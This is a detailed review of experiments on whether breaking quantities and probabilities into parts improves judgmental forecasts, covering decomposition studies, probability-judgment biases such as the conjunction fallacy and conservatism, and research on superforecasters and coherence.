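Sorting old data can produce patterns by accident, so MacGregor and Armstrong ran a new experiment. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed versions of ten questions. The participants made 1,078 estimates. The table shows the geometric mean of their individual error ratios.

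| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct | Recomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents to date | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
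| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. Only five of the ten differences were individually statistically significant: the improvements for the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and the deterioration for the immigrants. None of the quantities was between 4,004 and 3.5 million, so the experiment can't show how large a number has to be before decomposition helps. MacGregor and Armstrong had lowered their threshold for "extreme" from eight digits to seven after reanalysing the older studies. Under the original definition, the area of the United States,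 one of the clearest successes, would not have counted as extreme.

Participants seem to have done the arithmetic themselves, since the decomposed forms included arithmetic steps between the estimates and participants later judged how likely their answer was to be within 10% of the truth. But they had a prescribed rule for combining their estimates, so apart from slips their answers followed from those estimates, and the experiment again measured the benefit of decomposition.

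Estimating in parts helped most on questions where direct estimates were far too low. A quarter of those who estimated the area of the United States directly put it at 10,000 square miles or less, which is smaller than Massachusetts. Three-quarters of the direct estimates for auto accidents were about 1.5 million or less, when the correct figure was 24.1 million.

MacGregor and Armstrong's recomposed error of 1.86 for accidents does not fit their other figures. They report that a quarter of the recomposed estimates were at or below about 1.2 million and another quarter were at or above about 63 million. Even if all the other estimates had been exactly right, the geometric mean of the error ratios would have been 2.7. One of the printed figures is probably wrong, although decomposition still appears to have helped a great deal.

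### Why the immigrants went wrong

The middle half of the direct estimates for Argentine immigrants ran from 2,000 to 20,000, a factor of ten. The middle half of the estimates recomposed from parts ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, a factor of nearly 140. MacGregor and Armstrong found that the answers to each part, which was meant to be easier than the whole question, were as widely spread as the answers to the whole question, and that the errors in the parts were not independent.

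Because log errors add when estimates are multiplied, a breakdown like this will almost certainly increase the spread. For example, if three components each varied by a factor of ten and their errors were independent, their product would vary by a factor of about 54. With a correlation of only about 0.26 between the errors, the product would vary by a factor of nearly 140.

The recomposed estimates were also biased. Even their lower quartile, 4,000, was above the correct answer of 2,800, so at least three-quarters of them were too high. The breakdown included the population of the United States, which the researchers had assumed people would know. The median estimate of it was wrong by a factor of 1.97, too small an error to explain the result. The rest of the bias presumably came from the other components. To get from some 250 million people to 2,800 immigrants, those components have to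 reduce the number by a factor of about 90,000, which requires very small fractions. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small numbers, just as they underestimate very large ones. If so, the breakdown replaced an ordinary number with extreme ones that people tend to misjudge. The breakdown for bank failures, the other small quantity that decomposition made much harder to estimate, also included the national population.

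The question about immigrants is a counterexample to the earlier advice to decompose where people know least. Among the six questions for which participants rated their own knowledge, those answering directly gave this one the lowest rating, 2.15 out of 10, so anyone choosing by ignorance alone would have decomposed it first. The wheat question had almost as low a rating, 2.24, but its parts were easier to estimate than the total, and decomposition cut the error from 45.71 to 6.92. For the circulation of TV Guide, another large and uncertain number, the parts were no easier to estimate than the total, and decomposition failed.

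MacGregor and Armstrong therefore suggest a pretest with 20 people for important questions. Decomposition is worth considering if their direct estimates are very uncertain and the highest quarter of those estimates average seven digits or more. The forecaster should then compare how widely the direct estimates, the component estimates and the recomposed estimates vary, and use direct estimates if those vary least.

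That last step can fail badly, because comparing people's answers with one another can reveal noise but not a bias they all share. According to the printed figures for auto accidents, the middle half of the direct estimates varied by a factor of 15, and the middle half of the recomposed estimates by a factor of 52. The rule would have chosen the direct estimates, which were closer together because nearly everyone had guessed far too low.

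### Confidence

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, proposes a simpler test: decompose only when people can estimate the components more accurately or more confidently than the target. Accuracy is the better criterion, but forecasters seldom know it in advance. Confidence is easy to ask about, but in the Oregon experiment it was much too high. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who worked through the parts expected 32.6% to be that close, but only 9.0% were.

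Decomposition reduced overconfidence from 28.0 percentage points to 23.6 because people became less sure of their answers. The share of answers within 10% of the truth fell slightly. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work of decomposing may have lowered people's confidence.

Connolly and Dean did not find even this modest improvement when they asked advanced programming students how long their own software projects would take. The students estimated ranges of times for whole projects and for their subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimates, and dividing the projects into tasks did not widen the ranges. The students knew the work and were predicting something that had not yet happened, so their task was closer to ordinary forecasting than a question about tobacco is.

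### Breakdowns people make for themselves

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers wrote the breakdown. Armstrong and colleagues chose parts because people had good general information about them, so their results show what a well-chosen breakdown can do. They did not yet know the answers, so they could not have worked backward from them, but they still did a difficult part of the job for their students. The abstract of *Structuring knowledge retrieval* acknowledges the same limitation, because in practice the estimator has to devise the algorithm. The example of the Argentine immigrants shows that even researchers who specialise in decomposition can devise a bad breakdown.

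In a small trial in the 1975 paper, 11 people broke up two questions for themselves, and another 11 received ready-made breakdowns. The self-made breakdowns did worse on both questions. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few people only a very large difference would have been.

Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1990), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, tried training people to estimate quantities in parts. They gave participants questions, each with a wrong answer, and asked whether that answer was too high or too low. After four questions, participants took a tutorial on building an algorithm from facts they knew or could estimate, then wrote one for each of four more questions. Most managed to do so, but the proportion of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this gain might be due to practice on the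 first four questions.

The test was coarse, because someone whose estimate improved from 50 times too low to five times too low might still make the same decision about the answer on the page. Participants also made the final decision themselves, so they could build a sound algorithm and then disregard its result. Even so, the results differ sharply from those with ready-made breakdowns, and wrong facts seem to be one reason. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people can learn to write complete and useful algorithms, but that using wrong facts in them can seriously bias the result.

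Breaking a question into parts can also make it harder to answer. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, which cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that the smaller judgments may be more complex or less familiar than the original one, and that making many of them is tiring. A commenter on the essay adds that someone else's sub-questions can take up the time a person would have spent on more natural ones of their own.

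### Trends, seasons and special events

Experiments on time series come closer to what business forecasters do. Participants see past values, such as monthly sales, and forecast the next ones. A shop might sell a little more each year, much more every December, and unpredictably more or less from month to month. Somebody looking at the whole graph can easily mistake high December sales for a rising trend, or a random jump for a lasting change.

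Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, tested a computer program called GRAFFECT that let people judge the trend, seasonal pattern and irregular remainder of a data series one at a time. The user first fitted a trend to the graph with a mouse, and the program stored it and removed it from the data. This made the seasonal pattern easier to see, and the user modelled that next. The program then removed the seasonal pattern too, and the user extended the irregular remainder. Finally, the program combined the user's judgments into a forecast.

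The resulting forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgment. They also beat a standard statistical method that seasonally adjusts the data and then forecasts from an average of past values, giving recent ones the most weight. Because the software combined the components, the forecasts necessarily followed from them, as in the 1975 experiment. The software also redrew the graph after each step, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing cleaner data rather than from making separate judgments.

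Special events such as promotions and strikes complicate the task further, because several can affect sales in the same month. In *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information* (2005), Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson examined how people adjust a series for such events, with and without a decision aid based on decomposition. According to Lawrence and colleagues' survey, forecasts were more accurate when people had to estimate each event's effect separately than when they estimated the combined effect.

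The survey lists these two studies among the few that had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group making whole judgments. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* objects that splitting up a time series is quite different from multiplying probabilities for a yes-or-no question, so the studies offer only weak support for the latter. This seems right, because a forecaster extending a sales graph has data on every component and can see the trend and seasonal pattern in past sales, while someone estimating whether a merger will close may have no comparable record for any of the steps.

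The aid helped people in the experiment on special events, but it helped no more when they had the most information to deal with, which the researchers had not expected. If decomposition worked mainly by relieving an overloaded memory, as the CIA's chapter for analysts suggests, it should have helped most in that case.

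## Experiments on building probabilities from parts

When researchers ask the same person for both a probability and the parts it is built from, they can test whether the two agree as well as whether decomposition helps. Experiments on probabilities support decomposition much less strongly than experiments on extreme quantities do.

### Forecasts of real events

In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (1988), Wright, Saunders and Ayton asked 36 students to forecast events such as the pound falling below one dollar in the next two months. The students judged the probabilities of some compound events directly, and also gave the simple and conditional probabilities needed to calculate them.

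The recomposed forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or in resolution, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happened from those that didn't. The students also forecast compound events directly about as well as they forecast simple ones. This is a problem for the "divide and conquer" approach, which depends on simple probabilities being easier to judge. Of the 36 students, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, so forecasters who want to use the odds rule would probably do better to estimate probabilities and convert them.

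Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain why one would expect coherence to help by comparing probability judgments to measurements. A forecaster whose probabilities contradict one another can't be systematically well calibrated, just as nobody can measure accurately with an elastic ruler. But measurements can be consistent and still wrong, as they are with a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long. Recomposing makes probabilities coherent, but it magnifies any bias in the simple probabilities. Wright and his coauthors also suggest that the students may have thought about the events differently from the researchers, in which case the researchers' parts would have been no easier for them to judge. They therefore recommend letting forecasters break up problems in their own way, although people who did this when estimating quantities tended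 to do worse than people given ready-made parts.

In a later experiment on snooker (*Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting*, Wright, Rowe and colleagues, 1994), self-rated experts were more coherent than self-rated novices when they judged the chance that at least one of two events would happen. However, people's coherence was unrelated to their calibration.

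Small experiments can easily miss such a relationship. With 36 people, a correlation across individuals has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.3 would go undetected more than half the time. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with more statistical power. Poker novices, occasional players and experts judged the probabilities of events in the game and did an equivalent task with urns. More coherent people were more accurate, both across the three groups and across individuals.

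Zhu and colleagues explain both this result and the earlier null results with a model in which people estimate a probability by imagining a small sample of possibilities. A larger sample makes their estimates more accurate and more coherent. If this is right, coherence is a sign of careful thought, and making someone's answers coherent afterwards doesn't enlarge the sample behind them. That would explain how coherence could go with accuracy among poker players even though perfectly coherent recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated in the 1988 study.

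### Estimates of known proportions

Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, collected their own facts by survey so that they did not have to wait for outcomes. They asked 107 engineering undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, 24 yes-or-no questions about their lives and opinions. The questions came in 12 pairs, in which the first condition might cause the second. One pair was whether the student's mother had blue eyes and whether the student did. Other pairs linked high school typing lessons to fast typing, and following the university's football team to wanting a stadium on campus.

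Burns and Pearl then asked 58 graduate students to estimate how the undergraduates had answered, and paid them according to their accuracy. For each pair, half of the graduates estimated three proportions in the causal direction. For eye color, these were the share of mothers with blue eyes, the share of those mothers' children who had blue eyes, and the share of the other students who did. The other half worked in the opposite direction, starting with the students' eye color and estimating the mothers' from it.

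Bayes' rule converts either set of three probabilities into the other. Suppose a graduate thought that 30% of the mothers had blue eyes, as did 60% of those mothers' children and 10% of the other students. Blue-eyed students with blue-eyed mothers would then make up 18% of the class, and other blue-eyed students 7%. The chance that a blue-eyed student had a blue-eyed mother would be 18/25, or 0.72. Decision analysts routinely calculate such figures from causal judgments because they believe people find causes easier to think about.

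The 12 pairs allowed 48 comparisons between direct and computed estimates of a conditional probability. Only nine of the differences were statistically significant, and the computed estimate was better in five of those. Causal judgments were better than the others in six of the nine, which was a weaker advantage than Burns and Pearl had expected. The direct and computed estimates of each proportion came from different people, so the experiment can't show whether each person's answers agreed with one another.

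Burns and Pearl also describe earlier experiments by Gettys and colleagues, who compared people's direct judgments of odds with odds calculated from data the participants had seen. When the questions were about students' heights, scores, sex and majors, the direct judgments were almost as accurate as the calculated odds. The calculation was clearly better only in a version with urns. People may already know roughly how such traits go together, but they have no similar knowledge about urns.

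Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, did ask the same people for parts and wholes. In each of two experiments, 45 Princeton students briefly saw sets of 20 colored shapes on a screen. The researchers showed each set several times with a different question, and the students seem not to have noticed the repetition. A student might estimate what share of the shapes were red, what share were red squares, and what share of the red shapes were squares. The second experiment added a question about red shapes that were not squares.

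Two mathematically equivalent formulas give the share of red shapes that are squares. One divides the share of red squares by the share of red shapes, and the other divides it by the combined share of red squares and other red shapes. The two formulas gave very different results. The table shows the average absolute error in the second experiment.

| True conditional probability | Direct estimate | Divided by estimate for all red shapes | Divided by sum of the two kinds of red shape |
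|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

In the sets where 30% of the shapes had the color or shape in question and 10% had both, students estimated these shares at 29% and 17% on average. They were nearly right about the larger share but greatly overestimated the smaller one, so dividing the smaller by the larger gave a figure far too high. In the sets with the highest proportions, the first formula gave an average probability of 1.15, although a probability can't exceed 1. The second formula did better because students overestimated both kinds of red shape, and the errors partly cancelled in the division.

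These students were good at judging conditional probabilities directly. Calculating them from two seemingly simpler judgments would have produced bad estimates, even though the formula was correct.

### Where recomposing helped

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher compared two ways of getting probabilities from graduate business students for 32 general knowledge questions. They either asked for the probability directly or applied the law of total probability to estimates involving a related event. For example, to judge whether one city is larger than another, a student might estimate the chance that the first city is a national capital, the chance that it is larger if it is a capital, and the chance that it is larger if it isn't. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to see how much the answers changed, and measured accuracy with a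 quadratic score, a type that includes Brier's. In two experiments, the conditioned estimates were more stable and more accurate than the direct ones.

Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) also found that working from parts helped. They asked for probability distributions, which say how likely each possible value of a quantity is, and those recomposed from parts were better calibrated than direct ones. People usually make their ranges for an uncertain quantity too narrow. Combining several uncertain parts may widen the ranges, but not always enough, as Connolly and Dean found with programmers.

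Who did the arithmetic can't explain why these studies found a benefit when the others didn't, because the researchers calculated the recomposed probabilities in the unsuccessful studies too. Those calculations weren't especially long either, since Burns and Pearl combined three estimates and Zhao and colleagues combined as few as two.

The rule for combining the parts is a more likely reason. Kleinmuntz and colleagues averaged estimates, which lets random errors offset one another. Burns and Pearl, like Zhao and colleagues, divided one estimate by another, which can greatly enlarge an error when the denominator is small. The compound events that Wright and his coauthors used required multiplying as well as adding.

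The errors in the direct estimates also differed. Conditioning helped the business students partly by making their answers less extreme, but in Burns and Pearl's experiment, direct estimates were generally not extreme enough. In 65% of cases, the true proportion was closer to 0 or 1 than the average estimate was, so making the answers less extreme would probably have made them worse.

A commenter on *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* points out that a decomposition has to stop somewhere. Someone then has to judge the last components without breaking them down further. Whether decomposition helps therefore depends partly on the mistakes people make in judging those components and combining them. Psychologists have studied several of these mistakes at length.

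### When a combination seems more likely than one of its parts

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration describes Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and campaigned against discrimination and nuclear weapons. They asked people to rank several statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 85% ranked the second statement as more probable, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. When people instead rated the statements from 1 to 9, 82% still made it, and the average ratings were 5.6 for the combination and 3.5 for bank teller alone.

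Some critics thought people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews later experiments and reports that changing the task reduces the conjunction fallacy without eliminating it. The rate is between 10% and 50% when people place bets, or choose among options that include the bank teller who is not a feminist. It is typically between 20% and 40% when they estimate how many women in a group would fit each description. People also commit the fallacy when they bet on unique future events, which is closer to what forecasters do than judging a stranger from a description.

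A forecaster who commits this fallacy will give a detailed story too high a probability if she judges it as a whole. Multiplying conditional probabilities prevents this, but the fallacy can still affect a decomposition if one of the parts is itself a combination. Zhao and colleagues' first formula failed mainly for this reason, since it required an estimate for shapes that were both red and square.

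### When the parts add up to more than the whole

When people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities often add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. Tversky and Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A more specific description brings to mind reasons and examples that a general one doesn't, which makes the event seem more likely.

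In a third experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 557 people recruited online judged the probability of future events. In one striking example, people gave an average probability of 0.45 to NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Another group gave 0.47 to the merger happening and humans walking on Mars by 2050, and a further group gave 0.43 to the merger happening without humans walking on Mars. Those last two possibilities cover every way the merger could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 0.45, but they added up to 0.90.

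In all 12 sets of events, the average probabilities for the two parts added up to more than the average for the whole. Across the sets, the whole averaged 0.46 and the parts averaged 0.43 and 0.42, or 0.85 together. In five sets, the average for two events happening together was higher than the average for one of them alone. Each person answered only one question from a set, so nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

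Forecasters who list the ways something could happen and add up their probabilities should therefore expect the total to be too high. Conditional probabilities are safer. If a forecaster estimates the chance of a Mars landing, and the chance of a merger with and without one, the weighted average of the two merger estimates can't be higher than the larger estimate.

The effect is common but not universal. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked one group of Italian students for the probability that the cathedral in Milan was taller than Notre Dame in Paris, and another group for the probability that Notre Dame was taller. They told everyone that the heights differed, so the two probabilities should have added up to 1, but the averages added up to only 0.72. Each group seems to have seen little reason to believe the statement it was given.

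The wording of a question may also suggest a set of possibilities, and people may then spread their probabilities too evenly across it. For example, asking whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week can suggest two possibilities (it will or it won't) or seven (one for each day). The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated four of the original studies and replicated the results of some but not others.

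### Updating too little, or too much

The psychologist Ward Edwards described a different error in 1968. In his example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one by 3/7, so the four extra reds multiply them by about 30. The prior odds were even, so the answer is 0.97. People typically said between 0.7 and 0.8. A single red chip would justify 0.7, so they treated a fairly long run of draws as little stronger evidence than one draw. Edwards called this conservatism.

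This suggests that people can judge separate pieces of evidence but combine them badly. If so, they should estimate how strongly each piece favors one hypothesis and leave the multiplication to a machine. In 1968 Edwards and colleagues proposed systems that work this way. Such systems make the final probabilities more coherent, but any gain in accuracy depends on the estimates people supply and on how badly they would have done without help. Wright and colleagues' 2009 chapter cites two experiments in which conservatism was weaker in realistic tasks than in the laboratory, so experiments with urns and bags of chips may exaggerate the need for such systems.

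People can also update too much. Lichtenstein and MacGregor described a factory in which 15% of light bulbs are defective and a scanner classifies 80% of bulbs correctly, whether they are good or defective. The question is how likely a bulb is to be defective if the scanner marks it as defective. Of 1,000 bulbs, the scanner would mark 120 of the 150 defective ones and 170 of the 850 good ones, so the answer is 120/290, or 0.41. Many people answer 0.80, the accuracy of the scanner. In log-odds, they move more than twice as far from 15% as the evidence justifies.

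### Following a supplied procedure

The light bulb problem states all the components, so it tests only whether people can combine them. Lichtenstein and MacGregor gave 305 volunteers this problem and a similar one about screening children for dyslexia. They varied the order and gave help on whichever problem came first. Without help, only 9% of answers were within 0.10 of the correct one, and 48% repeated the accuracy of the scanner or test.

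One group received a 13-step form to fill in. On the first problem, 38% of them came close to the right answer, and nobody gave the test's accuracy as their answer. On the second problem, without the form, only 3% came close and 51% gave the test's accuracy. Only one of the 29 people who came close with the form did so again without it, so the group had followed the procedure without learning why it worked.

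About half of the people using the form made an arithmetic mistake, and a third miscopied numbers from one line to another. As a result, 22% of the answers were impossible as probabilities because they were negative or greater than 1, and the largest was 4,934.4.

The researchers then asked people whether the calculated answer seemed sensible, and invited anyone who disagreed to give a better one. Of the 17 people with impossible answers who replied, 10 thought the answers were sensible, while 13 of the 29 with roughly correct answers rejected them. Only one of the 20 people who gave a new figure was nearly right. Forecasters face the same choice after completing a decomposition. A forecaster who overrides the calculation may know something it omits, as the merger forecaster might, but these people had all the relevant facts and no good reason to depart from the correct result.

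Teaching people why the method works was more effective. Another group read a six-page tutorial that explained how to sort 1,000 imaginary cases into a four-cell table. With the tutorial in front of them, 42% came close to the right answer, and 31% did so on the next problem without it. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, also found that brief teaching made people's probabilities more coherent. He gave 43 analysts similar sets of problems before and immediately after instruction in how to represent and combine information.

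### Noise or a wrong rule

Some of this incoherence might appear even in someone who reasons correctly. Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability by counting examples in memory, but misread some of them at random. Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 90 of them dry, and misreads a tenth of each kind. She will count 81 dry days and one wet day as dry, so she will estimate the chance of a dry day at 0.82 instead of 0.90. The same errors raise her estimate for a wet day from 0.10 to 0.18.

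If P is the correct probability and d is the chance of misreading a memory, a person's average estimate will be P + d − 2dP. This pulls estimates towards 0.5, most strongly when P is near 0 or 1. Random errors thus produce a systematic bias that looks like conservatism.

The same formula predicts that estimates for the parts of an event will add up to more than the estimate for the whole. With an error rate d of 0.1, the average estimate for an event with a probability of 0.4 is 0.42. If the event consists of two mutually exclusive possibilities with a probability of 0.2 each, their average estimates are 0.26 each, or 0.52 together. The excess is d for two parts and grows by d with each further part. But estimates for an event and its opposite should add up to 1 on average, because the biases cancel. People's estimates generally do, although the Milan cathedral question is an exception.

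Noise can also cause conjunction fallacies. If two estimates vary from moment to moment and the correct probabilities are close, the estimate that should be lower will sometimes come out higher. In the simplest version of the model, this can happen at most half the time. Costello and Watts argue that the 85% rate in the Linda problem is artificially high and that better-controlled experiments mostly give rates of about 50% or lower. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) objects that noise can produce the fallacy only for very likely or very unlikely events. This seems too strict, since the model requires only that the two correct probabilities be close. But equal noise in both estimates can't make the average rating for a combination higher than the average for one of its parts. That happened with Linda, so something besides equal noise must have contributed.

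Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from expressions in which the biases should cancel. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. If the correct values are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, an error rate of 0.1 would give average estimates of 0.34, 0.58, 0.26 and 0.66. All four estimates are wrong, but the expression is still zero. In two experiments, people's averages for expressions like this were very close to what probability theory requires, even though their separate judgments were biased. If people were using rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory, the errors would cancel only by luck.

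However, people could pass this test without reasoning correctly. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would also get zero. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes more generally that constant answers would produce much the same pattern across such expressions as human judgments do. People don't give constant answers, but someone who deliberately moved every estimate a fixed fraction of the way to 0.5 would also pass. The test therefore can't distinguish random misreading from habitual caution.

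In Zhao and colleagues' second experiment with colored shapes, the estimates for the two parts added up to between 0.07 and 0.13 more than the estimate for the whole, which fits random misreading at a rate of about 0.1. For future events such as the NASA merger, the average excess was 0.39. An error rate that high would have pushed all the average estimates into the range from 0.39 to 0.61, but those for the wholes and parts ran from 0.19 to 0.72. Random misreading at a single rate might therefore account for the excess when people judge what they have just seen on a screen, but not for the much larger excess when they imagine the future. Support theory seems more plausible there, because people have to construct the possibilities from the descriptions.

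Other researchers think people do use a wrong rule. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues propose that people judge the chance of two events together by averaging the separate probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. An average is higher than the lower of the two probabilities, so this rule would produce a conjunction fallacy almost every time unless noise pushed the estimate down. Noise would therefore make the fallacy rarer, whereas in Costello and Watts's account it makes the fallacy more common. Asking people the same questions repeatedly could help decide between the two accounts, by showing whether those whose answers vary most commit the fallacy more or less often.

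If noise causes the residual, asking the same question on several occasions and averaging should shrink the part that varies from day to day, but it won't remove the pull towards 0.5. That pull would compound across a chain of likely steps, like any other shared bias. Costello and Watts's model doesn't cover conditional probabilities, but if the same bias affects them, an error rate of 0.1 would lower each 0.9 step to 0.82 on average. Six such steps would then give a product of about 0.30 instead of 0.53, although the same error rate would barely change a direct estimate of the whole chain.

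## Forecasting tournaments, intelligence analysts and published chains of steps

The best-known modern advice to decompose comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Dan Gardner. The second of his *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* is to break seemingly intractable problems into tractable sub-problems, as Fermi did. Superforecasters are people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. According to Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, experiments have shown that following the commandments improves accuracy. But the tournament experiments tested a course of training in which decomposition was at most a small part.

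### What the training trials tested

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, asked volunteers 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. In the first year, one group learned about probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events and average independent evidence. Another group learned to think in scenarios. Its members practised giving probabilities that add up correctly, questioned their assumptions, looked for the main causes of an outcome, and imagined the best and worst cases. A control group received no training.

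Probability training improved Brier scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%. The project combined the two courses in the second year. Trained forecasters then beat the control group by 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. These comparisons include only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so they could be slightly misleading if training affected who attempted that many.

Scenario training came closest to decomposition, because it taught one of the rules for combining parts and encouraged people to look for causes. But the project never assigned a group just to break questions into parts. The later course taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, from comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) to wildcards, but decomposition was not among them. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* looked up the trial and concluded that nobody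 seems to have run a randomised test of the Ten Commandments.

Training can also help without changing the way people calculate. In the third year of the trials, trained forecasters made an average of 4.27 forecasts on each question they answered, compared with 1.90 in the control group. Statistical analysis suggested that part of the benefit of training in the first and third years came from forecasting more often on the same question. Advice to break a question into parts might work in a similar way, by giving people more reasons to return to the question when news arrives.

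In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts made using comparison classes were more accurate. Those made using post-mortems (reviews of earlier forecasts) were less accurate, probably because people conduct post-mortems after doing badly. A box for decomposition would have been equally hard to interpret, since people might mainly break up the questions they found hardest.

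### What good forecasters write

Written explanations are better evidence of how people work than boxes they tick afterwards. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score explanations submitted in several IARPA tournaments. They took the first explanation each person gave on a question and compared average scores with accuracy.

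Their software estimated whether an explanation used a comparison class. In one tournament, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Only the second explanation contains information that could become a base rate. The software also scored dialectical complexity, which is high when a writer weighs conflicting considerations instead of giving reasons for only one side.

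The best forecasters used more comparison classes, wrote more about the past, and showed more dialectical complexity. Training and teamwork improved accuracy and also made people's explanations more like those of superforecasters.

None of these measures recorded whether people had broken a question into parts. A comparison class can supply one component of a forecast, such as how often regulators block mergers, but it can also answer the whole question, as it could for the North Korean missile. The software also didn't compare the explanations with the forecasts. Someone who cited a launch rate implying a 10% chance and then forecast 40% would have received full credit for using a comparison class. These results therefore give some evidence of what good forecasters consider, but very little evidence of whether their numbers follow from it.

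### Coherent people and accurate people

Researchers can measure coherence without interpreting anyone's prose. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people apply rules such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. In three tournaments, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait or demographic measure in the study.

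In an earlier version of this work, Ho and Budescu (2020) gave the scale to 243 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The correlation between coherence and Brier score was −0.41, meaning that more coherent people tended to have lower errors. Squaring it gives 0.17, so differences in coherence accounted for about a sixth of the variation in Brier scores.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested the coherence of people already known to be accurate forecasters. These superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on every comparison, and better on some. However, the superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone without training, so some of the difference may have come from what the superforecasters learned in their teams.

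General ability could also explain much of the link between coherence and accuracy. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people a battery of tests that included the coherence scale, visual puzzles, vocabulary and number series, then repeated the study with 1,194 people. A single score for the whole battery correlated with forecast error at −0.71 in the first study and about −0.67 in the second. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. If the same ability makes people both coherent and accurate, making someone's probabilities agree may not improve their accuracy.

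Coherence can still help someone combine many people's forecasts. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which students judged the probabilities of related statements. For example, students judged the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

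Suppose a student answers 0.80, 0.10 and 0.70. The first two add up to 0.90, which is 0.20 more than the third. The smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent moves each one by a third of that difference, giving 0.73, 0.03 and 0.77. The distance between the original and adjusted answers measures the student's incoherence. Coherence weighting gives people with smaller distances more influence on the group's average.

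Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which coherence weighting made group forecasts more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. But *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that the benefit was larger on the questions that determined the weights than on unrelated ones, and Collins and colleagues found that coherence on one task predicted accuracy on others poorly. This suggests that coherence partly reflects knowledge of the subject. For example, a student who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give consistent answers without thinking about probability.

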